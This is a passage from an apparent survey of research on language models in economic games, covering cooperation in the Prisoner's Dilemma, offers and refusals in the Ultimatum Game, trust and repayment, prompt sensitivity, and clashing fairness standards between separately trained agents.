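Affonso also had the models play the Trust Game and the Ultimatum Game. On an index of trust from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model, scored lowest at 0.03, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66. Less cooperative models were not always less trusting, however. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated only 20 per cent of the time but scored 0.59, above the average for Anthropic's models.

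In the Ultimatum Game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, about what people offer, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. In another game, both players name the share they want and get nothing if the two demands add up to more than the whole. The models' demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent and were unrelated to how often a model cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### An uncertain end

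Affonso's study took its prompt format from earlier experiments by Akata and colleagues, and researchers had been running such games for several years. In 2024, Fontana and colleagues found that some leading models cooperated more than people do (cited in Gao and Raffo, 2026, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*). In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in evolutionary tournaments like Axelrod's. They told the models the chance that a match would end after each round and asked them to maximise their total score.

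Each of their main tournaments began with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten fixed strategies and two language models. Everyone played everyone else, and strategies that scored above average then took places from the rest. This happened four times. The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|
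| **10%** | 85% | 88% |
| **25%** | 77% | 87% |
| **75%** | 2% | 96% |

These chances correspond to continuation probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation at these payoffs only if the continuation probability is at least two thirds, so Gemini cooperated in the first two tournaments and stopped in the one with a probability of 0.25. GPT-4o Mini kept cooperating in that tournament and was extinct by the third phase. By the fifth, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places, and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection held the other eight. GPT-4o Mini's cooperation worked slightly better when the chance of ending was 10 per cent, and it grew from two places to three while Gemini stayed at two.

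Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that each developer's models have a lasting strategic character, with Gemini ruthless and OpenAI's models trusting. But they ran each tournament only once, and with so few players a small difference in score often disappears in rounding. In the 25 per cent tournament with the advanced models, no strategy gained or lost a place. Affonso's results also fit the description badly. The same two models cooperated 28.5 and 50.3 per cent of the time when they played ten-round games with a known end and a different set of partners. "Ruthless" and "trusting" may describe a model's reaction to particular rules better than its lasting character.

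### Does reasoning lower cooperation?

Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models cooperate less than ordinary ones. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four developers in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Cooperated | Reasoning model | Cooperated |
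|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| **Google** | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| **DeepSeek** | V3 | 3 | R1 | 0 |
| **Anthropic** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | The same, with extended thinking | 96 |

The differences between the paired OpenAI and Google models are large, but the models in each pair may differ in more than reasoning. Li and Shirado switched reasoning on and off in a single Claude model, and cooperation hardly changed. They also made GPT-4o reason in a one-round game where four players can each pay into a fund that doubles the money and shares it equally. GPT-4o paid in 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 33 per cent when it first worked through 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last was to "ensure self-interest", which already pushes the answer towards keeping the money.

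In a game played once, defection earns more whatever the others do, so a model that works this out has reasoned correctly. A repeated game is a better test of whether reasoning is harmful. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the fund game. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o's contributions then fell. With two of each, cooperation started at 57.5 per cent and ended below 50. However, to keep the models from recalling published advice on repeated games, Li and Shirado told them only that "future interactions are uncertain", so the models had little reason to plan for later rounds.

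In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game. Each copy saw its own last five rounds. In each round, each player chose one of two groups and decided how many of 20 tokens to put into that group's fund. The fund multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. In one of the groups, members could also spend a token to give another member one token or take three away from them.

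Ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, with LLaMA 3.3 70B the most generous. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. These results support Li and Shirado's, but those for o3-mini, whose reasoning effort is adjustable, do not. Its contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 41.5 and then 37.0, below the 40 tokens each player would have earned if nobody had contributed. The likely reason is punishment, because the ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 to 0.88. More reasoning made this model both contribute and waste more, as envy did among the learning agents in Harvest.

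LLaMA 3.3 70B's contributions here are hard to reconcile with its 20 per cent cooperation rate in Affonso's games. Affonso's study also compares three pairs of models with and without reasoning, and reasoning made little difference to cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without reasoning and 39.3 per cent with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5 and 26.5 per cent. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its ordinary one. The prompts in this study stated that the same two players would meet for ten rounds.

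A plausible explanation for this mixed evidence is that reasoning makes a model follow the incentives it has been told about. Reasoning would then lower cooperation in a single round, but not necessarily when the model knows it will meet the same partner again. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found support for this in small models that anyone can download. They had each model play 30 rounds against extortion strategies and against generous ones. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with generous partners than with extorters. In its written reasoning, the model often compared only the current round's payoffs. When they added a sentence saying that the best move for one round may not give the highest total, the difference rose to 80 points.

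The ordinary models in the same study treated generous partners and extorters almost alike, and the added sentence did not help them. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, cooperated more after a partner exploited it than after mutual cooperation. In separate one-round games with no information about the partner, the reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the ordinary ones 20 per cent, the reverse of what Li and Shirado found. The averages come from only five models, from different families, so they may reflect the particular models chosen.

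The ability to tell partners apart did not always increase the reasoning models' payoffs. Against extorters, they mostly ended up in mutual defection, although giving in yields a higher payoff. This resembles a responder rejecting an unfair offer in the Ultimatum Game. It is unclear whether the models defected because the terms were unfair or because they failed to identify cooperation as the higher-payoff choice.

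### Reciprocity or habit?

A high rate of cooperation after a partner's cooperation looks like direct reciprocity, but habit can produce the same numbers. Suppose that a model repeats its own last move 95 per cent of the time and ignores its partner, which plays tit-for-tat. The partner's last move is then a copy of what the model did two rounds ago. The model's next move matches that earlier move if it switches neither time or both times, which has a probability of

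0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

The model therefore cooperates 90.5 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and 9.5 per cent of the time after its partner defects. On Affonso's scale, a player that ignored its partner's moves would count as a strict reciprocator.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models each play ten-round games against a copy of itself, 10,000 games in all. A model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. They also compared each player's moves with four textbook rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. Most games did not clearly match any one rule. A program trained to recognise the rules labelled some of these unmatched games as tit-for-tat, and they made up 95 per cent of all games with that label.

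Some models clearly react to their partners, so habit cannot explain everything. The best evidence comes from partners whose moves don't depend on the model's. In Affonso's study, Anthropic's most capable models always cooperated with a program that always cooperates, and cooperated far less with one that always defects. The Opus and Sonnet models also cooperated in every first round, but their average cooperation rate fell to about 70 per cent in the second, when they had seen only one move from their partner. Han and colleagues tested smaller or cheaper models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and only against copies of themselves, so both studies may be right about the models they tested.

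Changing partners is another way to test for direct reciprocity, which requires the same two players to meet again. In the human data that Gao and Raffo use, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. None of the five small, older models they tested showed a similar drop. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both conditions, and the cooperation rate of Microsoft's Phi Mini rose from 28 to 50 per cent when partners changed. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single run of 100 rounds per condition, and the model with changing partners always faced a partner with no memory.

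A model can also match people's average behaviour while following different rules. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment in which each player chose one move for all its neighbours in a network. They tried nine publicly downloadable models and continued with Llama 4, whose average behaviour was closest to people's. Its cooperation, like people's, fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. In a grid of 625 players, people cooperated 37 per cent of the time and the model 29 per cent.

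The resemblance was weaker at the level of individual players. People varied more than twice as much as copies of the model did in how often they cooperated. Both people and the model responded to their neighbours differently depending on their own last move. But after a player had cooperated, the model's probability of cooperating again differed from the human probability by 39 percentage points on average for a given share of cooperating neighbours. After a player had defected, more cooperation among the neighbours changed the model's probability of cooperating in the opposite direction from people's. Replacing a fifth of the players with random ones brought the model closer to people on several measures, but it still responded to neighbours differently than people did.

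### The same game in other words

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves a game's incentives unchanged. A player who cares only about points should behave the same whether the payoffs are in pence or pounds. Han and colleagues tested this with ten multipliers between 0.01 and 1,000. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across these multipliers.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
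|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the payoffs were tiny fractions and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary sizes. The other models changed less and followed different patterns, so an average across models would hide most of the effect. The size of the effect also varied across the five prompt languages. Han and colleagues do not know whether the effect comes from the size of the numbers or from how they are written, for example with a decimal point.

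Some of their instructions had the opposite of the intended effect. Each player was told either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish, whatever the multiplier. All five models did so with the two smallest multipliers, where the difference for Qwen was 91 points. Han and colleagues offer no explanation, but the cause may be their prompt, which presents the game as a police interrogation. A "cooperative" suspect is one who confesses, which in this game means defecting. If the models read the word this way, they followed the instruction correctly, but the experimenters' measure counted their confessions as a failure to cooperate.

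Even the layout of a prompt can change how often a model cooperates. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.2 that it was a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, using a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. They ran 30 ten-round games for each version. When both players had the bulleted list, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower than when both had the paragraph. Against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Cooperating with such a program earns 3 points per round and defecting earns 5, so switching to the table must have turned almost constant cooperation into almost constant defection.

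The same change shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms made GPT-5.2 more cooperative, but changing how the prompt presented the history of play made little difference. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test each claim about each model with several versions of the prompt.

The gap between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models is 70 points, less than the effect of layout on GPT-5.2 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Affonso varied the letters and the order of the options, which rules out a preference for a particular letter or position. But the study did not test other cover stories, goals or personalities on a large scale, so its ranking of the models may hold only for the way it described the games.

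## Language models in the Ultimatum and Trust Games

The two players in the Ultimatum and Trust Games face different choices, so researchers can examine what a language model offers and refuses in the Ultimatum Game, and how much it invests and repays in the Trust Game. A model that is generous in one role can be selfish in another. One of Affonso's models, for instance, seldom cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma but invested readily in the Trust Game.

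### What models offer and refuse

Without special instructions, models tend to make offers close to human ones. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent the profile of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, an international poll. In a game played once, agents offered an average of 41.0 per cent of the sum, compared with about 40 per cent for people. Responders refused low offers much more often than high ones.

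Instructions change this behaviour, though less than their wording implies. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told six models to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them divide 10 dollars in each of 2,700 games. When asked to name their strategy, greedy proposers chose a greedy opening in 896 of 899 games, and fair proposers chose a fair one in 848 of 900. But greedy proposers ended up with only 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average, while Yadav and colleagues had expected at least 70. Selfless responders who accepted what they called an unfavourable offer still received 4.37 dollars on average. Yadav and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models to be cooperative, but they did not test any models without that training.

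The rules may also explain the greedy proposers' modest share. A refusal led to a new offer, and the players got nothing only if they failed to agree within five rounds. The 10 dollars did not shrink between rounds, so responders could haggle by refusing early offers and lose nothing unless the rounds ran out. Two fair agents always reached a deal, while two greedy agents did so in 93.7 per cent of games and got nothing in the rest.

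Yadav and colleagues also asked agents to think about their own or the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions before moving. They report that this brings agents closer to human norms than ordinary step-by-step reasoning does. For opening offers, though, thinking about the other player reduced the average deviation by 0.16, only slightly more than the 0.14 reduction from giving no reasoning instruction. The advantage was larger when responders accepted offers. Most effects of the reasoning method disappeared in a second analysis that allowed for similarities between related games, but the effects of the assigned beliefs largely remained. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that define the "norms". A fair proposer had to keep exactly half, so one that offered 40 per cent, as people do, would count as deviating.

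### Do refusals discipline proposers?

A refusal can make later offers fairer only if proposers respond to it. Guan and colleagues had 300 pairs of agents play the Ultimatum Game for ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40.0 per cent in the first round to 26.9 per cent in the tenth. The refusal rate peaked at 19.0 per cent in round seven and dropped to about 2 per cent by the end.

Suppose that responders always accept 40. A proposer who offers 26.9 instead keeps 73.1 rather than 60 if the responder accepts. The lower offer therefore pays unless responders refuse it more than

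1 − 60/73.1 = 18 per cent

of the time. The overall refusal rate briefly reached that level, so low offers may have gained proposers little or nothing around round seven. But then the responders gave in. In the last round proposers earned about 72 on average, compared with at most 60 in the first. Refusals may have slowed the fall in offers, but they did not stop it.

The timing of the refusals is also evidence of why the responders refused. An agent that dislikes inequality should refuse most in the last round, when offers are lowest, whereas one that refuses to get better offers later has no reason to refuse then. The responders almost never refused at the end, which fits the second motive if they knew which round was the last. It would also fit if they had learned that refusing did not help. Guan and colleagues regard the pattern as human-like, but in one-off games about half of human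 responders turn down offers below 30 per cent.

These averages don't show whether individual proposers ever reacted to a refusal. Researchers could compare each proposer's next offer after a refusal with its next offer after an acceptance. They could also remove the responder's power to refuse and measure how far offers fall.

In theory, responders can make proposers fair by refusing low offers, if they never give in. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 human proposers and 100 human responders who copied successful members of their own group. Offers were either 50 or 10 per cent. Adding programs that always refused 10 per cent made both groups fair, although about 58 programs were needed when people copied success very closely. Under that same condition, programs that always offered half had no effect,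 because they were just as generous to responders who would have accepted less.

A third kind of program offered half only to responders who would otherwise refuse, and it did better than the other two. Responders therefore benefited from having a high threshold for accepting offers, as they did when proposers were opportunistic in Nowak and colleagues' model of reputation. But Song and colleagues assumed that the program always knew the responder's threshold, and none of their agents was a language model.

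### Trust and repayment

The early evidence on trust comes from chatbots that are now several generations old. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in the Trust Game between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players start with 12 points. The sender can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the receiver gets three times that amount and can return any part of their new total.

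In the one-shot game, all three chatbots sent about half of their points, much like the 82 women in an earlier experiment. The chatbots returned between 23 and 32 per cent of what they held, compared with 17 per cent for the women. A sender breaks even when 17 to 25 per cent is returned, depending on the amount sent. On these averages, a sender would usually profit from trusting a chatbot but not from trusting a person.

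Repetition changed people's behaviour more consistently than the chatbots'. In six-round games with the same partner, people doubled their opening repayment to 34 per cent. ChatGPT-4 raised its own to 51 per cent, but Claude and Bard returned 17 to 21 per cent. Human senders also responded to how their partner had treated them, increasing their next investment by about 14 points when the receiver returned 10 percentage points more. ChatGPT-4 barely reacted, and Claude sent about 2 points less.

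Telling a chatbot to be selfish or unselfish changed its play at least twice as much as switching to another chatbot, but the effects were erratic. When told to be selfish, Claude as sender sent 20 per cent in the one-shot game, 66 per cent in the six-round game and 18 per cent in a version that might end early. Reciprocity may have been weak partly because each chatbot played against itself, with several games in each request, which is closer to writing out an example of a game than to dealing with a partner.

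In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had each model play ten rounds as the sender, with 10 dollars to invest in each round. The receiver was a program that always returned the same share of the tripled amount, either nothing, half or all of it. The model knew how many rounds were left and what the receiver had returned on average. The table shows the model's earnings as a percentage of the most it could have earned.

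| Model and instruction | Receiver returns nothing | Returns half | Returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit** | 93 | 90 | 75 |
| **GPT-4o Mini, maximise profit** | 94 | 83 | 70 |
| **o1-mini, maximise profit** | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| **o3-mini, maximise profit** | 100 | 67 | 40 |
| **o3-mini, be helpful** | 92 | 98 | 96 |
| **DeepSeek-R1, seek risk** | 57 | 99 | 98 |
| **o3-mini, seek risk** | 0 | 100 | 100 |

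The third and fourth rows show the collapse of trust that Li and colleagues report. A sender who never invests ends up with 100 dollars. The best possible results with the two generous receivers are 150 and 300 dollars, so that sender earns 67 and 33 per cent of the best possible, as o1-mini did. In one transcript, o1-mini described the game as one-shot and concluded that a receiver would keep everything. DeepSeek-R1 considered the same argument but then thought of sending a small amount as a test. It lost only about 7 dollars to the receiver that returned nothing, and with the other two it earned about 35 and 125 dollars more than a sender who never invests.

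Under backward induction, a sender should send nothing if the receiver is selfish and the last round is known. The mistake was to assume the receiver was selfish without checking. A sender that never invests never sees whether the receiver would return anything, so it gets no evidence that could correct the assumption. This is how trust stays absent in De Silva and Sigmund's populations.

But the collapse depended on the instruction. When Li and colleagues asked o3-mini to be helpful, it earned slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 from both generous receivers. When they asked it to seek risk, it gave all its money to the receiver that returned nothing, round after round. The results therefore show that o3-mini took its instruction too literally, not that it was distrustful in general.

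### Measuring a model's trustworthiness

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tried to measure a model's expectations about repayment before evidence changes them. They showed the model five past Trust Games and asked what fraction the trustee would return in a new one. A program then generated five new games, using the answer as the chance that trustees return each dollar, and showed them to the model in a fresh prompt. They repeated this procedure 30 times. The influence of the first games fades because each prompt contains only the five newest games, while the model's own expectation influences every answer.

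The expectation works like memories of earlier games. Suppose that it carries the weight of s remembered dollars, of which trustees returned a share μ. The investors in the five games send 25 dollars in all, which become 75. If the trustees return a share r of these, the model's next answer is

(sμ + 75r) / (s + 75).

The gap between the answer and μ therefore shrinks on average by a factor of 75/(s + 75) with each step. Human trustees return 37.2 per cent on average, and the spread of human results corresponds to an s of about 17. With these values of μ and s, a model that started at 90 per cent would move to about 80 per cent after one step and come within a percentage point of 37.2 per cent after 20 steps.

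Yan and colleagues applied the method to 20 models. GPT-4.1's answers came closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that trustees would return less. Some models' answers, including Qwen2.5 72B's, formed two separate peaks, as if they described two kinds of trustee.

The model is prompted to imagine that it is a behavioural economist predicting someone else's decision, so its answers show whether it expects others to repay trust, which is different from repaying trust itself. As a check, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play the trustee after seeing one earlier game, and compared its decisions with three predictions. The prediction based on its measured expectation had a correlation of 0.823 with its decisions, only slightly higher than the prediction based on human data (0.817) and one that began by treating all return rates as equally likely (0.794). All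 three took the earlier game into account, which probably explains most of their success.

Asking models directly whether they trust a partner is even less useful. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, had copies of a model make friendly conversation and then gave one of them a psychological questionnaire about the other. Three exchanges considerably raised GPT-4o's stated faith in its partner. But across the three models tested, stated trust was either barely correlated or strongly negatively correlated with behaviour, such as how much a model invested and how easily its partner persuaded it.

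### A norm or an imitation?

Economists have run thousands of these experiments, and language models' training data presumably includes descriptions of many of them. A model that has learned that proposers offer about 40 per cent and investors send about half could reproduce both figures without any general tendency to be fair. It might then behave quite differently in a real negotiation that does not look like an experiment.

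Some of the evidence suggests imitation. The chatbots that Ou and colleagues tested matched people best on the opening investment, which is the best-known result, and worst on how players respond to each other. Human choices also varied about twice as much as each chatbot's. Direct reciprocity would depend on what the investor had done, but GPT-4.1's predictions also depended on who the investor was. It expected a trustee to return 18 per cent to an investor described as cold and incompetent, 20 per cent to one who was only competent, 35 per cent to one who was only warm and 45 per cent to one who was both.

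In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in language models, either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity directly. Inducing sadness or disgust led the small model Qwen3 4B to refuse more unfair offers, as sad or disgusted people do. Across the study's tasks, prompted models reasoned calmly about the emotion and used it as a premise, roughly "because I feel this, I choose that". Their choices were often more extreme than people's. A prompted model's refusal could therefore be imitation, based on its theory of how sad people behave. Altering internal activity had smaller and less reliable effects, but they looked more human.

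Large simulations do not solve the problem. Guan and colleagues found that younger agents invested more than older ones, and that the difference became clearer as the population grew. Adding agents makes the estimate of the model's behaviour more precise, but if the model reproduces a stereotype about age, the results will still reflect that stereotype, even with a billion agents.

DeepSeek-R1 tested its partner by adjusting its investments to the amount returned, which is harder to explain as imitation. But a sender seeking profit would do the same, so this is evidence of calculation and leaves open whether the model follows a norm. A useful experiment has to distinguish between imitation, calculation and following a norm.

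One way would be to change the multiplier. All four Trust Game studies here tripled the investment. If each dollar sent became only 1.20 dollars, a trustee that imitated the human average would return 37 per cent, so the investor would get back 44 cents for each dollar sent. A selfish trustee would return nothing in a single game. One that followed a norm of not letting a trusting partner lose money would have to return at least 83 per cent. Researchers could also hide the Ultimatum Game in an unfamiliar story, make refusal final and tell the model that nobody will learn of it. If the model still refused bad terms, it would be hard to describe it as either calculating or copying a famous experiment. Training a model on text without any of the published studies would be a more direct test but much more expensive.

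People also learn norms by copying others, so imitation alone doesn't rule out that a model is following a norm. Proposers will make better offers to a responder that reliably refuses bad ones, however it learned to do so. But the evidence so far suggests that models often stop refusing bad offers when the wording changes, and this matters to proposers more than where the habit came from.

### Refusing on someone else's behalf

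If an agent turns down 2 dollars out of 10, the person it acts for loses the 2 dollars and, in a single deal, gets nothing in return except perhaps the satisfaction of seeing an unfair proposer punished. The case for refusing is stronger if many people use the same model, because proposers can learn what it rejects and offer all its users more. But the users would then face a social dilemma, since each would earn most from a copy that quietly accepted everything while the others kept offers high.

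Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, asked 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate it would be to refuse each possible offer out of 10. Some judged refusals by a person, and others judged refusals by a language model acting for a person. Participants could earn a bonus by choosing the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people believe others approve of.

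The overall difference in ratings was not statistically significant, although the researchers had expected people to object to refusals by a machine. The largest difference, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.11, for refusing an offer of nothing. Raters were slightly less approving of the model when offers were very low, so people may still object slightly to its refusals.

People may approve of an agent's behavior in general but not want their own agent to behave that way. Niszczota and Antoniou mention a similar conflict over self-driving cars: people think the cars should sacrifice their passenger to save more lives, but would not want to own one that did. The raters had no money at stake in the offers they judged. An experiment in which people chose their own agent's refusal threshold, and lost money when it refused an offer, would better show what they want.

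People were more critical of models that proposed a division. A month earlier, Niszczota and Antoniou had asked 1,153 British participants to judge a game in which the other side has to accept whatever it gets. Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both people and models, but they rated eight of the eleven possible splits as less appropriate when a model made them. The Americans also found it more acceptable to refuse a very generous offer if it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike seeing a model give away too much of its owner's money. An agent that represents someone may therefore have less freedom to be generous than that person would.

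### When people exploit the machine

A model that trusts people benefits only if they reciprocate. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had people play one-shot games with either another person or an AI agent that behaved as people do. In their Trust Game, both players get 30 points if the first does not trust the second. If the first does, the second can either share, giving each player 70, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

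Second players who had been trusted shared 75 per cent of the time with a person but only 34 per cent with an AI agent, although they had expected both to be about equally cooperative. As a result, first players who trusted earned about 53 points on average if they were human and about 24 if they were AI agents. First players could get 30 points by not trusting, so an AI agent that learned from its earnings would stop trusting people.

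The gap was smaller in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where people cooperated 49 per cent of the time with a person and 36 per cent with an AI agent. Karpus and colleagues also tested whether people just wanted to outscore the AI agent, using a game in which defecting against a cooperator put a player ahead but lowered that player's own payoff. People cooperated about equally with both kinds of partner in this game, so they seem to exploit AI agents mainly for personal gain. They also felt guilty about exploiting a person but not an AI agent. People might feel guilty if the agent were visibly acting for someone who would lose the money.

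Niszczota and Antoniou describe two later experiments, both from 2025, in which people were not lenient toward machines that took the larger share. Dvorak and colleagues found that responders in the Ultimatum Game demanded more when a language model made the offer, and Borthakur and colleagues found that they refused low offers from an AI more often than the same offers from a person. A 2003 study by Sanfey and colleagues had found the reverse with simpler computers, whose low offers upset people less. An agent that bargains with people today may have to offer them more than a person would, and may get less back when it entrusts money to them.

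## Agents that disagree about what is fair

Refusing unfair offers makes a proposer fairer only if both sides roughly agree on what is unfair. If their standards differ, a responder may refuse an offer that the proposer considers fair. Both then lose money, and each has reason to think the other was greedy.

### Three fair ways to share a machine

Suppose two companies, A and B, share a machine that can run for 12 hours a day. Each hour is worth 3 points to A and 1 point to B, and A can use at most 9 hours. If their agents can't agree on a division, the machine stands idle. Three common standards of fairness each give a different division.

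| Standard | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal split** | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| **Equal gain** | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| **Greatest total** | 9 | 3 | 27 | 3 | 30 |

Each standard is impartial, because an agent that followed it would recommend the same division whichever company it worked for. In all three divisions, neither company could get more without the other getting less.

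Now suppose that A's agent thinks the division with the greatest total is fair, B's agent thinks equal gain is fair, and each refuses any division that breaks its standard. Both claim 9 of the 12 hours, so the machine stands idle, although A would earn 9 points if its agent gave in, and B would earn 3 if its agent did. More refusals won't help, because each agent thinks it is already being fair.

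If the agents swapped standards, each would claim only 3 hours, leaving 6 unclaimed. The danger arises when each agent's standard favours its own side, and an owner who chooses the standard has an obvious reason to choose one that does.

### Agents trained apart

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied what happens when two companies train their agents separately and release them without agreeing on a standard. In their simplest game, two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different concerts.

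| | Column chooses Bach | Column chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the greatest total payoff, and Stravinsky gives equal payoffs. Tossing a shared coin to choose between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two payoffs, a third well-known standard of fairness. If the payoffs were 3, 2 for one concert and 2, 3 for the other, the coin toss would be the fair choice by every impartial standard. Agents can therefore sincerely disagree about what is fair only in a game that treats the players unequally.

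Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents, which account for their partner's learning, and then matched agents from different pairs. The newly matched agents cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the concert game, they often chose different concerts because some of the original pairs had settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky. The agents had picked up a standard of fairness by accident during training, without being given one.

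The second game takes place on a grid with two kinds of coin. The players can collect the first kind only by reaching it together. Always collecting these coins earns the greatest total reward but benefits one player more. The other player can reduce this inequality by sometimes taking a coin of the second kind, which only that player can collect. For this game, Stastny and colleagues used an elaborate form of tit-for-tat. Each agent learned to cooperate according to a given standard, and when its partner departed from that standard, it switched to minimizing the partner's reward.

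The table shows how well separately trained agents did together. A score of 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two standards, and a score of 0 is the result of mutual punishment.

| First agent accepts | Second accepts greatest total | Second accepts less inequality | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greatest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
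| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Separate training did little harm when the agents shared a standard. When their standards clashed, the score fell to 0.12 in one arrangement but stayed at 0.92 in the other. As with the machine, each agent in the low-scoring arrangement probably held the standard that favoured itself, so one took coins that it was owed under its own standard and the other punished it for cheating. With the standards reversed, probably neither did anything that the other would punish.

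Stastny and colleagues also prove that two agents can follow the best possible strategies by their own standards and still, from some point on, get no more than their opponent could limit them to. In the concert game, Row can limit Column to 1 point by always choosing Bach, and Column can limit Row to 2 by always choosing Stravinsky. If both punish in this way, both get nothing in every round. The theorem shows only that such strategies exist, and agents that eventually forgive could escape this outcome.

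The remedy was an agent with a list of standards it accepts. If its partner seems to be following a different standard on the list, the agent picks a standard from the list again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. The table shows that one flexible agent was enough to prevent the collapse.

A flexible agent paired with a stubborn one follows the stubborn one's standard. In the concert game, Row's owner would get 4 if only Column's agent were flexible, about 3 if both agents were, 2 if only Row's were, and nothing if neither were. These are the incentives in a game of chicken, so the owners face a new bargaining problem when they choose how flexible to make their agents. Stastny and colleagues' agents also knew each other's rewards, which real negotiators often hide.

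### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) that an agent should accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also gets less than the agent's own standard would give them. The rule is meant to let agents tolerate other standards of fairness without rewarding exaggerated claims.

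Suppose you think 12 points each is fair, and you both get 8 if you fail to agree. A deal that gives you 11 and your partner 13 would reward your partner for claiming a different standard. Splitting the points 10 to you and 11 to your partner avoids this, because your partner could have had 12 under your standard, and it still leaves you both better off than no deal.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each player what the other considers its fair share. If two players each think they deserve 6 coins out of 10, each gets 4 and they waste 2. But a player's claim affects only the other player's payoff, so a player loses nothing by exaggerating, whereas under Yudkowsky's rule it always loses something.

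The 2013 post doesn't explain how to apply the rule when the only choice is to accept or refuse. Yudkowsky's later online novel *planecrash* adds an element of chance, as Samin (2024) explains in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. Suppose that a responder thinks 5 coins out of 10 is fair, and the proposer offers 4 and keeps 6. The responder accepts with a probability p just under 5/6, so the proposer expects

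6 × p < 6 × 5/6 = 5.

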